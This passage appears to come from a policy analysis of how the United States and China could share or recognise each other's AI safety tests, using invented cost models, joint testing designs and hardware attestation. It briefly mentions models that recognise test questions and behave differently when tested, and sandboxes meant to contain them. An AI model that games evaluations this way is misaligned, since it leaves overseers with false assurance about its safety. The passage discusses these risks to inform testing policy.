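| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the pause, which in this example limits monitoring to 0.056 discoveries per month. After 18.9 months, the pause requires more monitoring than that. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause workable until month 31.8, but if the cost doubles, the two countries never agree. The pause also becomes unworkable sooner, at month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after a discovery.

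Rivals that are closer together have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of winning and losing without evidence and took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from another group's scenario. Gan also assumes that briefly overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, the leader reaches the final milestone first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, so the follower would have little reason to cheat if only that milestone mattered. The general result, that growing computing power shortens the warning time, depends much less on the chosen values than the dates do.

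Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm from exposing secrets. If Daley is right about how much monitoring can reveal, the real burden is higher and the pause would fail sooner, or never begin. Slower growth in computing power would help, since shortening the doubling time in the model from six months to three moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. An agreement that also limited new chips would therefore give both sides more time to respond, and large new data centres are among the few things each side can already monitor from outside.

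## Which forms of recognition could work between the United States and China?

The United States and China could most easily share testing methods and repeat each other's tests on open-weight models, because neither step requires one government to trust the other's results. Accepting each other's results for closed models would be more useful, but it is much further off. The case for each arrangement depends on how much a government would lose if a foreign assessment were wrong, and how much it would have to reveal to check that assessment.

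### When does relying on a foreign assessment pay?

As an illustration, let *q* be the chance that a favourable foreign assessment hides a serious defect, *L* the loss that the defect would cause, and *C* the cost of testing the product again at home. If a second test would catch every defect, relying on the foreign assessment pays when

$$qL < C$$

In an example with invented numbers, an electric kettle with a foreign safety certificate has a 1 in 100 chance of a hidden defect. The defect would cost $500,000 in injuries and a recall, and retesting the kettle would cost $20,000. The expected loss from relying on the certificate is only $5,000, so the host should accept it. Retesting would be worth the money only if the chance of a defect were above 1 in 25.

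A frontier model might have the same 1 in 100 chance of a hidden defect. The loss might be $10 billion, and a second test might cost $5 million. The expected loss from relying on the certificate would then be $100 million, 20 times the cost of testing again. Relying on it would be cheaper than testing again only if the chance of a hidden defect were below 1 in 2,000.

The size of the loss determines whether a second test is worthwhile. The loss is 20,000 times larger for the model than for the kettle, while a second test costs only 250 times as much. Even if an ally's assessments were ten times as reliable, the expected loss from relying on them would be $10 million, twice the cost of retesting. On these numbers, Britain and the United States were right to test the same models separately.

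A good track record is also much harder to establish for models. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 25 kettle certificates hides a serious defect, a host needs to see about 75 sound certificates in a row. For a limit of 1 in 2,000, it would need about 6,000 sound certificates, and developers have released far fewer frontier models than that. Between rivals, *q* also depends on what the other side would gain by lying, so honest reports on unimportant models are weak evidence that a report on an important one is honest.

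Real tests miss things, and they can expose secrets. If a check catches a share *d* of defects, costs *c* and reveals secrets worth *s*, the total expected cost is

$$(1-d)\,qL + c + s$$

The table applies this to the frontier model, again with invented numbers, in millions of dollars. The last row assumes a reciprocal deal, in which the host must also open its own laboratories.

| What the host does | Defects caught | Expected loss left | Cost of check | Secrets revealed | Total |
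|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the certificate | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Runs a limited test from outside | 50% | 50 | 2 | 1 | 53 |
| Tests with full access | 80% | 20 | 5 | 60 | 85 |

Full access catches the most defects, but it is worthwhile only if the secrets it reveals cost less than $28 million. That cost might well be below $28 million for allies and above it for rivals. In this example, distrust matters mostly because it makes a thorough check too expensive.

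The rule also assumes that someone can act on a test's results. If testers find a defect after a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, so *d* should count only the losses that a warning would still prevent.

### What can rivals share safely?

The risks of joint safety research vary with the kind of work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate*, identify four. The research could make AI more dangerous everywhere, or it could help the rival more than one's own side. It could also expose secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid in a study of cyberattacks. Finally, it could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

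They judge that rivals can work together more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. A protocol, such as a common format for incident reports, mostly consists of what both sides already know. Verification research looks for ways to confirm existing claims, so it need not uncover anything new about a model.

Evaluations are riskier, largely because of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. An evaluator who shares a technique like this may help the rival build a more capable system. A precise score for a dangerous skill can also give someone a target.

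This ranking is a problem for recognition, which depends on evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues considered only the risks and did not try to weigh the benefits. But they also find safer topics within evaluation, such as why tests give unreliable results, or how to test for false and biased answers. They cite an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

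Tests for loss of control should be easier to share than tests for hacking. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that many dangerous uses of AI, including attacks through unknown software flaws, have military or intelligence value that neither government is likely to give up. But both want AI systems to do what their makers intended.

### Five possible designs

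| Design | What one side relies on | Access needed | What cheating would gain | What each side would get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise methods, not results | The other's description of a test | None | Little, since the listener can try the method | Both: better tests and a view of the other's competence | The most useful details are sensitive |
| Repeat tests on open-weight models | The other's questions and most of its scores | Published weights and questions | Good publicity until someone reruns the test | US: a cheaper check on leading Chinese models. China: more credible results abroad | Developers may stop publishing weights |
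| Test one model together | Both teams' work on that model | Shared or identical software | A look at the other's tools and skills | Both: a measure of how often testers disagree | China has no clear counterpart to CAISI |
| Use a third country's assessors | The assessors' honesty, skill and security | Both sides' models, for the assessors only | Approval of a dangerous model, or the other side's secrets | Both: verdicts on closed models | Finding assessors that both accept |
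| Accept attested results | Hardware and an agreed test program | Expert examination of the hardware | A false result that looks proven | Both: scores for closed models | No system is ready for rival states |

### Sharing how to look for risks

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries share how they look for risks but not what they find. On red-teaming, American and Chinese experts could discuss how to set up an experiment, when a language model can replace a human attacker, and how to test AI agents that write code or browse the web. They would not reveal the specific attack tactics that work.

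Knight and Singer apply the same principle to uplift studies of biological risk, in which harmless substances can stand in for dangerous ones. The two countries could compare laboratory security and their choice of substitutes without disclosing how their experts get the most help from a model, or how much biological knowledge makes a model dangerous. They could also discuss filters and usage limits around a model, but not techniques that require access to its inner workings.

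Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that American officials should work with the leading developers to prepare for these talks, since the developers know which details would give away valuable information. Singer also sees signs that China now has more to contribute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks resembled his company's. Sheehan adds that China has years of experience running mandatory registration and testing without dramatically slowing its industry.

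Sharing methods is the easiest design to begin, but the details that Knight and Singer would withhold can determine the score. A model might complete 20 per cent of a set of tasks when a tester gives it plain instructions, and 45 per cent when an expert coaches it. Two governments could honestly follow the same published method, and one could report 20 per cent while the other reported 45. Sharing methods would let each government check whether the other was testing for the right danger, but it wouldn't make their pass marks comparable.

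Shared methods can also give both countries the same blind spots. If both use the same test questions, a model that has learned to recognise those questions could mislead both, and the second test would add very little. The two sides would do better to agree on what makes a good test and then write their questions separately.

Even technical standards could become political. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments and companies often use standards bodies to advance their own interests, although they consider serious misuse by China the exception. Cai Cuihong, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, worries that AI security could become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. Chinese experts will be less willing to explain their methods if they expect Washington to use what they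 say to justify new restrictions.

### Repeating each other's tests on open-weight models

Open-weight models are the most promising place to start, according to the AI policy researcher Kristy Loke and the computer scientist Stephen Casper in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). They say that such models are easy to check, that both governments want them to flourish, and that a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against them. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group that might eventually write shared standards for high-risk open models.

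A Chinese institute could publish its test questions and a model's answers, and CAISI could rerun some of the questions on the same weights. Suppose the institute publishes 400 answers and has falsified 20 of them. If CAISI reruns 60 questions chosen at random, or 15 per cent of the test, it has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one with a falsified answer. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so one mismatch would prove little, but CAISI would know where to look more closely.

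Rerunning a test can expose a false score, but it cannot show whether the test was too easy. CAISI would still want to add its own questions, as it already does when it tests Chinese models. Recognition would save it time, which it could spend on the dangers that the Chinese institute had missed.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. The US and Chinese governments could ask developers to routinely leave time for such testing, so that testers in the other country could warn them before release.

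Running the largest open models also takes a well-equipped laboratory. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. Researchers anywhere may inspect the model, but few could afford to repeat a long series of tests on it.

Open models may also become scarce. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and limiting access to approved users. In the United States, the voluntary testing process that the June 2026 order created covers only closed models, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*, so American officials have no formal step at which a Chinese assessment of an open model could count.

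### Testing one model together

In a joint test, experts from both countries would evaluate the same model and compare their findings. They could use an open model that neither government considers sensitive, because the purpose would be to learn about the testers.

If the two teams gave verdicts on 20 dangers and disagreed on 4, one team must have been wrong in each of those 4 cases. At least 4 of their 40 verdicts would then be mistaken, an average error rate of at least 10 per cent. Agreement would be less informative, since both teams can make the same mistake. But even a rough error rate would help both governments estimate how much of *q* comes from honest error, which no existing exercise between allies has measured.

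Bucknall and colleagues consider jointly written question sets fairly safe. They worry more about exercises that give a partner privileged access to testing systems or to the model, because the partner could tamper with either. The two teams could avoid most of this risk by working on separate computers with open-source software, such as UK AISI's testing framework, Inspect. Neither team would then gain much by cheating, though either could hold back its best techniques while watching the other's.

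Secret test questions are harder to handle. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without requiring its owner to disclose it. If such tools mature, each side could test a shared model with its own questions without revealing them to the other.

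The United States and the Soviet Union did something comparable in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. Scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which helped the two governments agree on how to verify limits on underground tests. The parallel is imperfect because both teams knew exactly what they were trying to measure, while AI testers still disagree about that.

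China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan suggested several subjects at a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, including how to evaluate loss-of-control risks, how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test, and how to build a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) that can contain such a model. These are good choices because both countries need answers that neither seems to have yet.

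It is less clear who would take part for China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions, so it could arrange a joint test. But the testers would have to come from its members, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### Assessors in a third country

A third country's experts could test closed models from both countries and pass on only their verdicts. In the earlier invented example, suppose these experts catch 70 per cent of defects, charge $5 million, and reduce the cost of exposed secrets from $60 million to $10 million. The total cost would be $45 million, less than for any option in the earlier table. But a body that holds both countries' secrets is an attractive target for spies. If the risk of infiltration pushed the cost of exposed secrets above $18 million, the limited outside test would again be the better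 choice.

Knight and Singer suggest that Britain could help sustain the conversation, because its AI Security Institute has the expertise and can talk to both governments. Britain would find it harder to act as a neutral assessor. The institute tested Kimi K3 together with CAISI, so Chinese officials could reasonably see it as an American partner. Britain also depends on American goodwill for access to closed models, as the June 2026 order showed. A country with weaker ties to Washington might look more neutral, but American developers would be less willing to hand over their models.

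The objection to a large international organisation is that neither government is likely to accept verdicts from a body it associates with the other. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. China has since launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Tsinghua CISS, the university's security studies centre, writes that some in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group.

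MacCarthy proposes a more commercial version, in which a neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks, and authorised auditors would test models against them. The United States could require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to host foreign open models only if they had passed. China could set up a similar system or "piggy-back" on the American one.

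Unlike most of the other designs, this plan would give Chinese developers a reason to submit to testing. The leverage would be weaker than in the audit dispute, though, because a developer shut out of American sites could still publish its weights elsewhere. The standards body would also have to be independent in practice. If Washington chose the standards and the auditors, the plan would amount to the American-defined compliance framework that Cai says China would not accept.

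### Accepting attested results

Results backed by attestation would be the closest thing to real recognition of a closed model's assessment. One government would accept a score produced in the other's territory because secure hardware had signed it. China could then check the leading American models, which it cannot run itself. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, the United States could use attested results in place of open-weight testing.

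But the arrangement would reward cheating more than the others would. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a country helping to develop a verification system could plant a "verification backdoor" and later use it to fake compliance. The other government would then have good reason to believe a false score. The researchers suggest developing such systems in the open and paying generous rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. That would help with software, but outsiders cannot inspect a finished chip nearly as easily.

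The two countries could still begin the research now, since this is one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider less challenging for rivals. They think joint development would also make both sides more willing to trust the finished system. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, note that Washington and Moscow worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques during the Cold War. A practical first project would be to attest a test of an open model, because each side could run the same test and check the attested score.

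### False assurance

Critics can object that partial recognition is worse than none. Officials, companies and the public may conclude that the models are safe because the two governments "recognise" each other's tests, although no one has confirmed more than a score on a narrow test. If the host therefore drops its own limited check, the expected cost in the earlier example rises from $53 million to $100 million.

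Open weights strengthen this objection. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. It also describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports the committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A test of the model alone might not have revealed what it could do inside that tool.

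These are good reasons not to accept a rival's certificate in place of one's own test. They are much weaker reasons to avoid sharing methods or rerunning tests, which add to what a government knows and give it no reason to stop checking. The two governments could also limit the claims in any joint statement by naming the exact model version, test and conditions, and by setting an expiry date. They would be wise to avoid the word "safe", and perhaps "recognition" too.

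The danger would remain, because developers would still advertise favourable results and politicians would still simplify them. This is another reason to begin with methods, which produce no certificate to misuse.

### Is there enough trade to justify it?

Mutual recognition is meant to spare exporters a second test, but the United States and China trade few models in the ordinary sense. MacCarthy writes that China has approved no American model for domestic use, although Chinese researchers access some through foreign proxies. Chinese authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they say allow American surveillance.

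American companies do use Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Cursor. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen on cheap models, so the share across the whole economy could be much lower. But Washington would rather discourage this use than make it easier, and AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that officials are considering a disclosure rule for that purpose.

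The objection is right about the usual commercial benefit, since neither government has much reason to save the other's developers the cost of a second test, and that cost is small compared with the possible loss. But, as Castro (2025) argues in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, a model that helps someone design a biological weapon endangers everyone, wherever its developer is based. Each government would therefore benefit from information about the other's models even if it bans them from its own market.

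The United States and China also have a commercial reason to agree on testing methods. American and Chinese developers compete for customers worldwide, and Castro warns that a major accident could lead third countries to impose duplicative testing requirements on both. If Washington and Beijing had already agreed on good methods, those countries could adopt them instead of inventing their own. ITIF's *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), a summary of Castro's argument by an American technology think tank, adds that such technical cooperation doesn't require shared laws. Developers in both countries would save money if a single set of tests satisfied most foreign regulators, even if the two governments never accepted each other's results.
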